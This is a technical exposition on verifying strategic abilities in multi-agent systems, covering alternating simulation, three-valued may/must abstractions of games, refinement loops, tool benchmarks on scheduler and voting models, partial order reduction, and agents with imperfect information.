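The running time probably cannot be improved much further. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation* (Groote and Martens, 2024) shows that even ordinary simulation between systems with n states has no O(n^(2−ε))-time algorithm, for any ε > 0, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This widely used conjecture states, roughly, that no method for propositional satisfiability is substantially faster than trying all assignments. Ordinary simulation is the one-agent case of A-simulation, so the bound also applies to A-simulation.

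Alternating trace containment is much harder to decide than alternating simulation. Alur and colleagues proved it EXPTIME-complete, although one abstract of their paper gives 2EXPTIME. They prove the lower bound by reduction from the problem of whether an agent can enforce a formula of linear temporal logic, which takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. They translate the formula into a system that produces exactly the runs satisfying it, and then ask about trace containment. Because this system is exponentially larger than the formula, the difficulty is only singly exponential in the size of the system. Even someone who needs only trace containment, the weaker relation, may therefore prefer to look for an alternating simulation, which implies it and takes polynomial time to find.

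All these algorithms take both systems as explicit lists of states and transitions, which rules them out for most concrete systems. One alternative is to prove the relation by hand, as Belardinelli and colleagues did for two simplified models of a voting protocol. The other is to build the abstract model so that the relation holds by construction. One way to do this is to have each abstract state stand for a group of concrete states with the same label. A gets an abstract move that confines the next state to certain groups only if A has an action that does the same in every concrete state of the current group. The opponents can choose freely among those groups. The relation that pairs each concrete state with its group is then an A-simulation. The move "go" meets this condition because the robots can reach "through" from both "left open" and "right open". It would fail if the group also included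 a state where both gates are shut.

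## Abstract models with three truth values

We can use the three-state model of the gate to prove what the two robots can do together, but not to disprove anything, because we built it by taking powers away from them. To disprove an ability, we need a model in which the robots can do at least as much as in the concrete system and their opponents at most as much. Some formulas need both kinds of model at once. For example, to prove ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through, we must show that agent 3 has one power and that the robots lack another.

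The solution is to put both approximations into one abstract model, where a formula can be true, false or unknown. A formula that is true or false in the abstract model has the same value in the concrete system, even if it contains negations and several coalitions. A formula that is unknown in the abstract model may be either true or false in the concrete system.

### How merging states creates false abilities

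To build an abstract model, we group the concrete states and make each group one abstract state. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh (2005) call an abstraction sound for a logic if every formula that holds in an abstract state also holds in all the corresponding concrete states. Soundness can be impossible with two truth values, because the states in a group may differ in what a coalition can do.

Suppose a robot stands outside a door and has only one action, "push". If the door is unlocked, pushing takes the robot inside. If it is locked, the robot stays outside and the door stays locked. We merge the states "unlocked" and "locked" into one abstract state, "outside". Pushing from this state can lead either to "inside" or back to "outside". If we let the robot choose the outcome, it can choose "inside", and ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside comes out true. But the robot has no such choice in the original system, and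 if the door is locked, it can push forever without getting in.

We could instead resolve the choice against the robot. Pushing might then lead back to "outside" every time, so the false proof disappears. But if we treated the lack of a proof as a refutation, we would conclude that ¬⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside is true, which is wrong when the door is unlocked. The robot can get inside from one of the merged states but not from the other, so the only correct answer for "outside" is "unknown".

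Köster and Lohmann, in *Abstraction for Model Checking Modular Interpreted Systems over ATL* (2010), conclude that nondeterminism created by merging states must work against the formula being proved, so it must work against A when the formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ and in A's favour when the formula is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ. Their method therefore builds a separate abstraction for each strategic operator in a formula. For an operator without a negation, a member of A keeps only the actions available in every state of a merged group, while an opponent gets every action available in at least one. For a negated operator, the rules are swapped. The algorithm answers "true" or "unknown".

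In the example, a team of four agents wants to send a message from one member to another but can only do so through agents of a different team. A relaying agent has 256 local states, but an abstract version with four is enough to prove that the team can deliver the message. Using a separate abstraction for each operator keeps the abstractions small, but someone has to design them all by hand.

### May and must transitions

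A single abstract model can serve both purposes if it has two sets of transitions. Without agents, the definitions for two groups g and h are:

- There is a may-transition from g to h if some concrete state in g has a transition to some state in h.
- There is a must-transition from g to h if every concrete state in g has a transition to some state in h.

The may-transitions over-approximate what the concrete system can do, and the must-transitions under-approximate it. A proposition is true in a group of states if it is true in every state in the group, false if it is false in every one, and unknown otherwise.

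*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives the matching rule for the CTL formula AX φ ("φ holds in every next state"). The formula is true if φ is true in every may-successor, false if φ is false in a must-successor, and otherwise unknown. In the door example, "outside" has may-transitions to "inside" and to itself, but no must-transition, because the unlocked and locked states lead to different groups. AX inside is therefore unknown at "outside".

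In a game, we apply the two approximations to each side separately. Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2017), in *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, do this with two kinds of strategy. A must-strategy uses only moves from the under-approximation, and a may-strategy can use any move from the over-approximation. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is

- true if A has a must-strategy for which ψ is true on every outcome, with the opponents free to use all their may-transitions;
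- false if, for every may-strategy of A, ψ is false on some outcome that the opponents can produce with must-transitions alone;
- unknown in all other cases.

To prove A's ability, we underestimate A and overestimate its opponents, and to refute it we do the reverse. Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "unknown" unchanged. A disjunction is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that this semantics agrees with the ordinary one when the two approximations coincide and every label is definite.

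### Must-transitions to sets of states

De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (2004), found that must-transitions between single groups lose information unnecessarily. Their example has five states. State s₁ leads to s₃, s₂ leads to s₄, and both s₃ and s₄ lead to s₅, where r is true. Propositions p and q are both true in s₃ and both false in s₄. (The printed example makes q false in s₃ too, but the argument only works if it is true there.) The formula

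EX((p ∨ ¬q) ∧ EX r)

is true at s₁ and at s₂, so we would like to merge these two states and still be able to prove it.

We cannot also merge s₃ and s₄. s₃ satisfies p ∨ ¬q because p is true, and s₄ satisfies it because q is false, so in a merged state p, q and the disjunction would all be unknown. But if we keep s₃ and s₄ apart, s₁ and s₂ have no successor group in common, so the group {s₁, s₂} has no must-transition and the formula is unknown there.

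De Alfaro and colleagues solve this by allowing a must-transition to lead to a set of groups. Such a transition exists if every concrete state in the source group has a transition into at least one group in the set. In the example, {s₁, s₂} has a must-transition to the set containing {s₃} and {s₄}. To prove an EX formula with this transition, we must show that the part after EX is true in both groups, as it is here.

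The same problem arises with ordinary program statements. For example, a program might have integer variables x, y and z, and an abstraction that records only whether x is odd, whether y is positive and whether z is negative. After the assignment x := z, x is odd exactly if z is, but the abstraction does not record whether z is odd, so the concrete states in a group cannot all reach the same group. But there is a must-transition to a set of two groups, one with x odd and one with x even, where y and z have the same recorded properties as before. This transition preserves the information that the assignment does not affect y or z.

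Some systems with infinitely many states have a finite abstraction only if sets are used. In *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking*, a paper from the same conference, Dams and Namjoshi describe a system with infinitely many initial states. Each initial state has a single path, which runs through states labelled p and ends in a state labelled q, and there is no limit on the length of these paths. The property to check is that each initial state has a path that stays in p-states unless it reaches q.

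No finite model with single-target must-transitions can prove this. One of its abstract states would have to represent infinitely many of the initial states, and the proof would need a path of must-transitions from that state. If this path reached q after k steps, all the concrete paths would have to reach q within k steps, but not all of them do. If it never reached q, the concrete paths would have to stay in p-states forever, which they don't.

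If must-transitions can lead to sets of abstract states, two abstract states are enough, one for all the p-states and one for all the q-states. Every p-state leads to a p-state or a q-state, so there is a must-transition from the first abstract state to the set containing both. In either case, the property still holds from the next state. Dams and Namjoshi get the same effect with a "focus" step, which splits an abstract state into more precise cases during a proof.

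### Abstract games and the refinement relation

In the framework of de Alfaro and colleagues, an abstract game for two players consists of

- a set of states, which may be infinite;
- for each state, the one player who moves there;
- for each state s, a non-empty set May(s) of possible next states;
- for each state s, a non-empty collection Must(s) of sets of states, each of which contains at least one member of May(s);
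- for each proposition, the states where it must be true and the states where it may be true, with the first set contained in the second.

In a must-move, the player whose turn it is picks a set U from Must(s), and the next state is then chosen nondeterministically from U. A player therefore never benefits from picking a set when one of its proper subsets is also in Must(s), so only the minimal sets matter. A concrete game is the special case in which every label is definite and Must(s) contains exactly the one-element sets {t} for t in May(s).

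State s refines state s′ if a relation R contains the pair (s, s′) and every pair in R meets four conditions:

1. Every proposition that is definitely true or false at s′ has the same value at s.
2. The same player moves at s and s′.
3. For every t in May(s), there is a t′ in May(s′) such that (t, t′) is in R.
4. For every U′ in Must(s′), there is a U in Must(s) such that every t in U is related by R to some t′ in U′.

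Refinement can thus remove may-transitions and strengthen must-transitions, in the same way for both players. This is the main difference from A-simulation, which gives one side more power and the other less. Under refinement, either player's must-strategy in the abstract game has a counterpart in every refined game.

To build an abstract game from a concrete one, we group the states so that the same player moves at every state in a group, and define the may- and must-transitions as above. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that every concrete state then refines its group, and that abstracting in two stages gives the same result as abstracting in one. The second result did not hold in an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, which had only single-target must-transitions, and the assignment x := z shows why.

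### The alternating μ-calculus

De Alfaro and colleagues state their results for the alternating μ-calculus (AMC), a logic more general than ATL. Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= p | x | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | μx.φ,

where x is a variable that stands for a set of states. The formula μx.φ denotes the smallest set x that is equal to the set of states where φ holds. To ensure that such a set exists, every x in φ must be inside an even number of negations. The dual νx.φ denotes the largest such set.

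These operators turn the backward computations for ATL into formulas, as we saw for "until". Likewise, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p becomes νx.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X x). Nesting the two operators gives formulas that ATL cannot express. For example,

νy.μx.((p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X y) ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X x)

means that A can make p true infinitely often.

On an abstract game, each formula has a must-set of states, where it is definitely true, and a may-set, where it is not definitely false. The rules for the "next" operator depend on who moves at a given state.

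| Who moves at s | s is in the must-set of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ if | s is in the may-set of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ if |
|---|---|---|
| a member of A | some set in Must(s) lies entirely in the must-set of φ | some state in May(s) is in the may-set of φ |
| an opponent of A | every state in May(s) is in the must-set of φ | every set in Must(s) contains a state from the may-set of φ |

The bottom right entry is the least obvious. If some set in Must(s) contained no state from the may-set of φ, the opponent could choose that set and make φ definitely false in the next state, however the nondeterminism was resolved.

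The must-set of ¬φ consists of all states outside the may-set of φ, and its may-set consists of all states outside the must-set of φ. To evaluate μ and ν, one runs the usual backward computation twice, once with each column of the table. The must-set always lies inside the may-set. A formula is true at states in its must-set, false at states outside its may-set, and unknown at the remaining states.

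For the door, Must(outside) has one minimal set, {inside, outside}. The must-set of ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F inside starts as {inside} and never grows, because it does not contain that minimal set. The may-set grows to include "outside", since "inside" is a possible next state. The formula is therefore unknown at "outside", as it should be.

### Preservation, determinacy and completeness

The preservation theorem covers the whole logic. If s refines s′, every closed AMC formula (one without free variables) that is true or false at s′ has the same value at s. Negations can occur anywhere and a formula can name both players, unlike in the fragment that A-simulation preserves. De Alfaro and colleagues mention security protocols as an application that needs this generality, because the correctness conditions of such protocols can contain nested abilities of both players.

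Conversely, if every state has finitely many transitions and all definite answers at s′ carry over to s, then s refines s′, so no looser relation would preserve all definite answers. Formulas without μ and ν are enough to detect a failure of refinement.

An unknown answer has a clear meaning in terms of strategies. In an ordinary turn-based game with an objective such as "reach the goal" or "visit p infinitely often", exactly one side can enforce what it wants. De Alfaro and colleagues prove a three-valued version of this determinacy for abstract games. For every such objective, exactly one of the following is true:

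- A has a must-strategy that achieves the objective.
- The opponents have a must-strategy that prevents it.
- Neither side has a winning must-strategy, but both have a may-strategy that wins against the other side's must-strategies.

The door is an example of the last case. If we split "outside" into its two concrete states, the robot wins from one and loses from the other.

A formula can be "unknown" in a group of concrete states even when it has the same truth value in all of them. For example, if p is true in one state of a group and false in another, p ∨ ¬p is unknown in the group, although it is true in every state. This happens because the semantics computes the value of a disjunction from the values of its parts, without considering how the parts depend on each other. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) directly study how the truth of CTL formulas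 depends on refinement, using one modal operator for "in some refinement" and another for "in all refinements". They establish upper and lower bounds on the set of laws these operators obey.

De Alfaro and colleagues also show that, for a given grouping, no other model in any format yields more definite answers than theirs about what is reachable in one step. Earlier optimality results compared only models with single-target must-transitions.

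If a safety formula, one that uses only ν and no μ, is true in a concrete game, it can be proved using some finite abstract game, even when the concrete game has infinitely many states. We can build this abstract game by grouping states that agree on all subformulas of the formula. This doesn't help us find the abstraction, though, because we would already need to know where the subformulas hold.

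The result does not extend to formulas about eventually reaching a goal. Dams and Namjoshi consider a program that starts with any integer and repeatedly adds or subtracts 1. It can reach 0 from every starting point. If we group the integers into "negative", "zero" and "positive", subtracting 1 gives a must-transition from "positive" to the set of "positive" and "zero". The outcome could be "positive" every time, so the abstract model leaves it unknown whether the program can reach 0. More groups would not help, since the distance to 0 has no upper bound. A fairness condition helps by ruling out such endless loops in the abstract model. With fairness conditions and focus steps, Dams and Namjoshi obtain finite abstractions for all properties expressible in the ordinary μ-calculus, which has no coalitions.

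### The price of sets, and the restriction to turns

Must-transitions to sets turn even a system with one player into a game, because the nondeterminism acts as an opponent. For CTL, the complexity in the size of the model rises from NLOGSPACE-complete to PTIME-complete, although linear time is still enough. For the extended logic CTL\*, the complexity rises from PSPACE-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete.

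The AMC has no such jump, since the concrete systems are already games. De Alfaro and colleagues translate an abstract game into an ordinary one by adding a state for each set in Must(s), from which the play can continue to any member of the set. The translation takes linear time, so checking an abstract game is as hard as checking a concrete one of the same size. Checking whether one abstract game refines another is PTIME-complete, like checking alternating simulation.

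However, the number of sets can be a problem. If a group contains k concrete states with m transitions each, picking one transition for each state gives a minimal set, so there can be up to mᵏ minimal sets.

A more basic restriction is that players must take turns. De Alfaro and colleagues note that their ideas extend to turn-based games with several players, but not directly to games with simultaneous moves. Their definition assigns each state to one player, who picks a set of next states. When the two robots act at the same time, neither can pick such a set alone.

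Three-valued determinacy, as stated, also fails for simultaneous moves. In the gate game with simultaneous opening, neither side can enforce its result. May- and must-strategies coincide in this concrete game, so neither side has a winning strategy of either kind, an outcome the theorem does not allow for.

Ball and Kupferman (2006), in *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems*, removed the restriction by using abstract alternating transition systems, in which any number of agents can act at once. Each agent has one set of transitions that over-approximates its power and another that under-approximates it. Ball and Kupferman define a three-valued semantics for the AMC on these models, and their relation between models takes a set of agents as a parameter, as A-simulation does. According to Belardinelli and Lomuscio, the method abstracts only the "next" operator directly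 and handles everything else by the usual fixed-point computations. It therefore requires all agents to see the whole state.

Agents in alternating transition systems choose sets of next states instead of named actions, but Laroussinie and colleagues proved that every concurrent game structure is related by an alternating bisimulation to some alternating transition system, and vice versa.

The translation may need extra states. For example, a single "jam" state is not enough at an open gate. Each robot's choice of the open gate would have to allow both "through" and "jam", because the other robot decides between them, so the two robots' sets would share two states instead of one. A simple solution is to use three "jam" states, for the cases where only robot 1, only robot 2, or both pick the shut gate.

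### The merged gate again

Merging "left open" and "right open" into "open" gives an abstract model with the four states "start", "open", "through" and "jam". Whether ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through is true in this model depends on whether an abstract move must be the same concrete action in every state of a group.

In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) keep the concrete action names. They use Strategy Logic, which is more expressive than ATL because it treats strategies as objects that a formula can assign to agents. A joint action has a may-transition from one group of concrete states to another if it leads there from at least one state in the first group, and a must-transition if it leads there from every state in the first group. For the merged gate, this gives the following transitions.

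| Robots' joint action at "open" | May lead to | Must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | through, jam | nothing |
| right, right | through, jam | nothing |
| left, right | jam | jam |
| right, left | jam | jam |

No joint action is certain to lead to "through", so the formula is not true. But if both robots pick left, no must-transition in the model proves failure, so the formula is not false either, and its value is unknown.

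In the framework of de Alfaro and colleagues, an abstract move can correspond to different actions in different concrete states. We apply it by treating the two robots as one player and agent 3 as the other, which makes the gate game turn-based. The robots can reach "through" from both concrete states, so {through} is one of the sets in Must(open), and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through is true. By the same reasoning, {jam} is another.

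The same model also proves ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F jam, which was false in the three-state model, and refutes ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G ¬through. But since it treats the robots as one player, it cannot show what robot 1 can do alone. Alternating transition systems avoid this limitation because they have no action names to preserve, and with the three "jam" states each robot has the same choices at "left open" as at "right open".

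Free matching thus gives more definite answers, but the robots have to see the concrete state to turn the abstract strategy into actions, as with "go" in the three-state model. If they could not see which gate was open, the answer "true" would be wrong for them.

Belardinelli and colleagues point out that when action names stay the same, an abstract must-strategy corresponds to exactly one concrete strategy. In each concrete state, the agents do what the abstract strategy prescribes for that state's group, so they need to know only the group. This is useful when agents have limited information. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone also use three-valued abstractions for this setting in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*.

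Keeping the names makes some abilities unprovable, and in the 2023 framework the merged gate loses more of them than one might expect. Because a formula of Strategy Logic can assign the same strategy to different agents, all agents and all states share one list of must-actions. Every joint action composed from this list must have a must-transition in every group. Neither "left" nor "right" can be on the list, since both robots might pick the same one. The list is therefore empty, and even ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F jam is unknown, although the robots can jam the gate without looking if one picks left and the other right.

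Renaming the robots' actions "the open gate" and "the shut gate", as in the first section, makes ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through true even with fixed names. But someone has to think of the renaming, and carrying out the renamed actions requires seeing which gate is open. Without the renaming, fixed names give a definite answer only once we split "open" back into its two concrete states.

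## Refining an abstraction, and what the tools have verified

We knew how to split "open" because we knew the two gates require different actions. A program without this knowledge can find such splits by tracing an unknown answer back to the place in the abstract model that causes it. The resulting loop has five steps.

1. Group the concrete states and build the abstract model, with its may- and must-transitions.
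2. Check the formula on the abstract model.
3. If the answer is true or false, stop. By the preservation theorem, the concrete system has the same answer.
4. If the answer is unknown, find a state and a transition, or a state and a proposition, that cause it.
5. Split that state's group so that the concrete states in each part agree on the transition or proposition, and go back to step 2 with the new groups.

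Step 4 retraces the check to find why a formula is unknown at a state. The cause can be a proposition that is unknown there, or a may-transition with no matching must-transition. If the formula is unknown only because the answer at a next state is unknown, the search moves to that state.

### One round at the gate

We start with the merged gate and keep the action names "left" and "right". As we saw, the first check of ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through returns "unknown".

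To find the cause, we search forward from "start". The robots have no choice there, and everything agent 3 can do leads to "open", so the search moves to "open". All the labels there are definite, but if both robots pick left, they may reach "through" or "jam", and neither is certain. We therefore split "open" into "left open", where this joint action leads to "through", and "right open", where it leads to "jam".

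In the second check, the robots are certain to succeed at "left open" if both pick left, and at "right open" if both pick right. The formula is true at "start", and the loop stops.

This round has only reproduced the concrete game. The loop saves work when the concrete states contain details that don't matter for the formula. Suppose agent 3 also writes a number from 1 to 100 on a board whenever it opens a gate. The concrete game now has 203 states, and "open" stands for 200 of them. The same split produces two groups of 100, and the loop stops with five abstract states, without anyone having to specify that the number is irrelevant.

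### When the loop ends

If the concrete system has n states, the loop can make at most n − 1 splits, because each split adds at least one group. Once every group contains a single state, the may- and must-transitions are the same and every answer is definite. The loop therefore always ends for a finite system, but in the worst case it ends with the concrete system itself, after more work than checking that system directly.

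For an infinite system, the refinement loop may run forever. In Dams and Namjoshi's example, a program adds or subtracts 1, and grouping all positive numbers together leaves it unknown whether the program can reach 0. Splitting off 1 settles the question for 1, and splitting off 2 then settles it for 2, but however many numbers are split off, the answer for the group of all larger numbers stays unknown.

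A split can also turn a definite answer into an unknown one. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) shows this with a controller for an aircraft's landing gear. The controller has three bits of memory, and the first bit is 0 when the gear is extended and 1 when it is retracted. If we put all eight states in one group, the group has a must-transition to itself, so we can prove the trivial formula EX true, "there is a next state". Now we split the group by the first bit. Some states in the group with first bit 0 lead back to that group and others lead to the group with first bit 1, so the first group has no must-transition to either. EX true becomes unknown at the states where the gear is extended.

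Must-transitions to sets of groups solve this problem, since every state still leads to one group or the other. An earlier proposal kept the old abstract states next to the new ones. This preserved the old answers, but refinement then failed to make further properties provable. Onderka and Ratschan suspect that so few tools exist for three-valued refinement partly because the frameworks that do work are conceptually complex. The one earlier tool they name, Yasm, does not support the bitwise operations that are common in machine code.

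### Splitting inputs instead of states

Their free tool, machine-check, refines the inputs to a system. An abstract state is a string of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or unknown. The tool simulates the system from its initial state, at first with every input bit unknown. If the answer is unknown, it picks a state, replaces an unknown input bit there with two cases, 0 and 1, and simulates again. It can also set bits of an abstract state to unknown if they seem irrelevant, which keeps the model small.

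Every transition in such a model is both a may- and a must-transition, because each abstract input stands for at least one input that the system can receive. Only the labels can be unknown, so standard model-checking algorithms suffice. Onderka and Ratschan prove that refinement never loses a definite answer if the tool keeps its earlier splits. They also prove that the refinement loop ends if there are finitely many abstract states and inputs and each round makes the model strictly more precise. This requires the tool to be able to find such a refinement whenever the answer is still unknown, and they prove that machine-check can.

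The landing gear controller has a bug. If the aircraft loses power in flight while the gear is retracted, the controller restarts in state 000 with the lever still set to "retract". It then reaches a state from which no movement of the lever will extend the gear. This violates AG EF extended, the requirement that a state with the gear extended can be reached from every reachable state. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), the more common kind of loop, cannot check this requirement because it works by removing false counterexample runs, and no single run can show that the gear has become impossible to extend.

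In this example, splitting states takes three rounds to find the bug, while splitting inputs takes one if the tool picks the input that follows the restart. Onderka and Ratschan based the example on a real bug that machine-check found in a machine-code program.

The tool gives definite answers for the whole ordinary μ-calculus, but not for coalition abilities. EF extended expresses an ability of the pilot only if the pilot supplies all the inputs.

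### Abstractions chosen by hand

Three experiments with multi-agent models used abstractions chosen by a person, with no refinement loop. Belardinelli and colleagues tested their three-valued abstraction for Strategy Logic on a scheduler. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) removes variables from a model of postal voting. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends that method to continuous time and applies it to a model based on Estonian elections.

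| System and instance | Without abstraction | With abstraction | Largest instance, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, 3 processes | 21 states, 3,726 s | 6 states, 0.15 s | 3 → 9 processes |
| Postal voting, 6 voters, 2 candidates | 34 million states, 170 s | 207,000 states, 2.2 s | 6 → 8 voters |
| Estonian voting, 4 voters, 3 candidates | 79 million states, 369 s | 400,000 states, about 5 s | 4 → 6 voters |

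The number of candidates is fixed in the last column. The scheduler without abstraction was limited by a three-hour time-out, and the voting models by memory.

All three gains are large, but none of the three formulas in the table expresses a coalition ability.

### Strategy Logic and the scheduler

A formula of Strategy Logic quantifies over strategies with ∃x and ∀x and then assigns them to agents. For example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through becomes

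∃x ∃y ∀z (1,x)(2,y)(3,z) F through.

A formula can change one agent's strategy while keeping the others fixed, so the logic can express that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. This expressiveness makes model checking non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

The preservation theorem of Belardinelli and colleagues covers every formula of Strategy Logic, and therefore all coalition abilities. Their tool handles formulas that give each agent exactly one strategy. It turns the three-valued model into two ordinary ones and passes them to MCMAS, an established model checker for multi-agent systems. In the model used to prove the formula, agents with ∃-strategies may use only must-actions, while agents with ∀-strategies may use all may-actions. The model used to refute the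 formula reverses these roles.

In the scheduler, processes compete for a resource that an arbiter grants to one of them at a time. The formula is true if no two processes ever hold the resource at once, whatever strategies the arbiter and the processes follow. An expert on the system merged all the states where at least one process is waiting. With nine processes, this reduces 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and 123 may-transitions. The tool derives the abstract model from a complete concrete one, so building it took 1,087 seconds, while checking it took less than 30. With ten processes, the concrete model no longer fitted into memory.

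All the quantifiers in the formula are universal, so it is equivalent to a CTL formula that begins with AG. An ordinary CTL algorithm decides such a formula in time linear in the size of the model, and a model with 21 states is tiny. The hour that MCMAS needed without abstraction is therefore due more to its algorithm for Strategy Logic than to the size of the system. Belardinelli and colleagues also checked 10,000 randomly generated Strategy Logic formulas on the same abstraction and got a definite answer for 83% of them. This is better evidence that the method works beyond a single formula, although random formulas may be easier to settle than the ones people want to verify.

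### Removing variables from voting models

Jamroga and Kim avoid building the concrete model. Their program takes a modular description, in which each agent is a small graph with variables, and the user names the variables to remove. The program first computes the values these variables might have at each location in the graphs. It then replaces every edge that uses a removed variable with one copy for each possible value. The result is another modular description, which the user can give to an ordinary model checker, in this case Uppaal. Users can also merge several variables into one, or remove a variable only at certain locations.

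If the computed sets of values contain every value that can occur, every run of the concrete system has a counterpart in the abstract model. This is ordinary simulation, or A-simulation with an empty coalition. It preserves the truth of formulas in ACTL\*, the part of CTL\* that has only the path quantifier A and allows negation only in front of propositions. An under-approximating version preserves their falsity. Jamroga and Kim leave the extension to strategic ability for future work.

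If such a result shows that a property holds on all runs, then every coalition can enforce the property and none can enforce its negation. Since this is true of every coalition, we cannot use it to learn which agents have a power that others lack. If the property fails on some run, we learn nothing about who could have prevented the failure.

For postal voting, the property in the table is that the authority never counts more votes than the packages it has sent, and never sends more packages than there are voters. The abstraction removes, among other things, each voter's memory of the vote and of having signed the declaration. Jamroga and Kim also tested a false property, that every voter has been sent a package by the time the authority collects the votes. Uppaal found a counterexample within about a hundredth of a second even in the full model, so abstraction could save almost no time.

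The continuous-time version adds clocks and deadlines and preserves the universal fragment of timed CTL, in which formulas can also bound the time until something happens. The Estonian model includes a coercer who punishes voters who cannot show they obeyed. The property in the table is that a voter can avoid punishment only by abstaining. If it holds, no coalition, with or without the voter, can enforce that the voter votes and goes unpunished.

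Kim and colleagues found that the size of the reduction depends heavily on which variables are removed. Removing the tally and the count of participants did not change the number of states, because both follow from the votes that the model still stored for each voter. The big reduction came from also removing each voter's chosen way of voting, and then the vote and punishment records of all voters except the one in the property. They see no easy way to select such variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system.

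### How far exact checking reaches

Better algorithms can also let a tool check a wider range of systems without abstraction. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a symbolic checker for all of ATL\* when agents see the whole state. The checker translates the temporal goal into an automaton, combines the automaton with the game, and solves the result as a game between the coalition and its opponents. One version handles infinite runs, and a much faster one handles systems whose runs always end.

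They tested the version for infinite runs on a scheduler with the same numbers of states as the one above, but with formulas that express real abilities:

⟨⟨Pᵢ⟩⟩G (waitingᵢ → F ¬waitingᵢ)

for each process i, meaning that process i can ensure that it never waits forever. With six processes, the model has 257 states. ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, and the Strategy Logic extension of MCMAS took 60,851 seconds, or almost 17 hours. The new tool was thus about 2,800 times as fast, without merging any states. With three processes, MCMAS took only 4 seconds here, compared with an hour for the scheduler formula in the abstraction experiment. A speed-up over one tool on one formula is therefore a poor measure of what abstraction contributes.

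In the version for finite runs, the largest test was a system of counters with more than three million states. The tool took less than an hour and a half to decide whether a coalition could bring a counter to its maximum. A variant that lists the states one by one took over 27 hours for fewer than half a million states. Formula length also limits the tool. In a test with nested goals on a model of about a thousand states, the running time grew exponentially from 12 goals onwards, and the translation into an automaton failed at 19 goals.

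Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. The defenders share a budget, and each of their actions uses part of it. The tool handled models with over a million states in under an hour. It also found the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee that a server does not remain compromised after ten steps. That budget was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule for when the defenders may respond. These rules stand in for the defenders' limited view of the network by restricting which actions are available, but a strategy can still depend on facts that a real defender would not see.

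Exact checking can handle a few million states, far fewer than the 10²⁰ positions of twenty robots, so abstraction is still needed. But some of the small examples used to demonstrate abstraction can now be checked exactly.

### Leaving out redundant orderings

Partial order reduction makes a model smaller without merging states. It is meant for asynchronous systems, in which agents act one after another in any order, except when they perform a shared action together. If ten agents each have one private action, there are 3,628,800 orderings, which pass through 1,024 states. If the order doesn't affect the property being checked, a checker can explore a single ordering with 11 states.

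*Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues, 2018) adapted this technique to coalitions. Two actions are treated as independent if no agent takes part in both and at least one of them is invisible, meaning that it changes no proposition in the formula and involves no member of the coalition. The reduction may drop some of the action sequences that differ only in the order of independent actions.

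Jamroga and colleagues proved that the reduction preserves strategic ability when each agent's strategy depends only on its own local state. The result applies only to formulas that do not nest strategic operators and do not contain "next", since dropping an ordering can change which state comes next. They believe that most properties of practical interest have this form, though the railway requirement from the first section does not.

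Surprisingly, the reduction does not work for agents who see the whole state. An agent's local state changes only through actions in which it takes part, so reordering the other agents' actions does not affect a strategy based on that local state. If the agent performs the same actions in the same order in two runs, the strategy allows either both runs or neither.

A strategy based on the whole state can depend on the order in which agents act. Suppose agent 1's strategy is to press a button only after agent 2 has moved. The run in which agent 2 moves first follows this strategy, but the run with the two actions swapped does not. If agent 2's move is invisible, the reduction may keep only one of these orderings, and the strategy's outcomes in the small model no longer represent all its outcomes in the full one. The argument also fails when all agents act at once, as in a concurrent game structure,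 because the other agents' choices can affect an agent's local state.

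## Agents that do not see the whole state

So far, an agent's strategy could depend on the whole current state, but few real agents see all of it. A robot sees only what its sensors cover, and a voter does not see other people's ballots. If a model leaves out these limits, a checker may report that a coalition can enforce an outcome when its members see too little to carry out the strategy.

### What agents see and remember

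To describe what agents see, we add a relation ~ₐ on the states for each agent a, where q ~ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell q and q′ apart. An agent must have the same actions in states that look the same to it, since otherwise it could learn the difference from its options. What it means for a strategy to be uniform depends on the agent's memory:

- A memoryless uniform strategy is a function f from states to actions with f(q) = f(q′) whenever q ~ₐ q′.
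- A uniform strategy with perfect recall is a function f from histories to actions with f(h) = f(h′) whenever h and h′ have the same length and look the same to a at every position.

A joint uniform strategy has one such function for each member of the coalition. The members can agree on a plan in advance, but they don't share what they see during the play.

Memory makes no difference to plain ATL when agents see the whole state, but it does when they see only part of it. Suppose the two robots of the gate game pass a window that shows which gate is open, and then have to choose in a dark corridor. Robots with perfect recall get through by remembering what they saw, but memoryless robots cannot be sure of getting through, because the two corridor states look the same to them.

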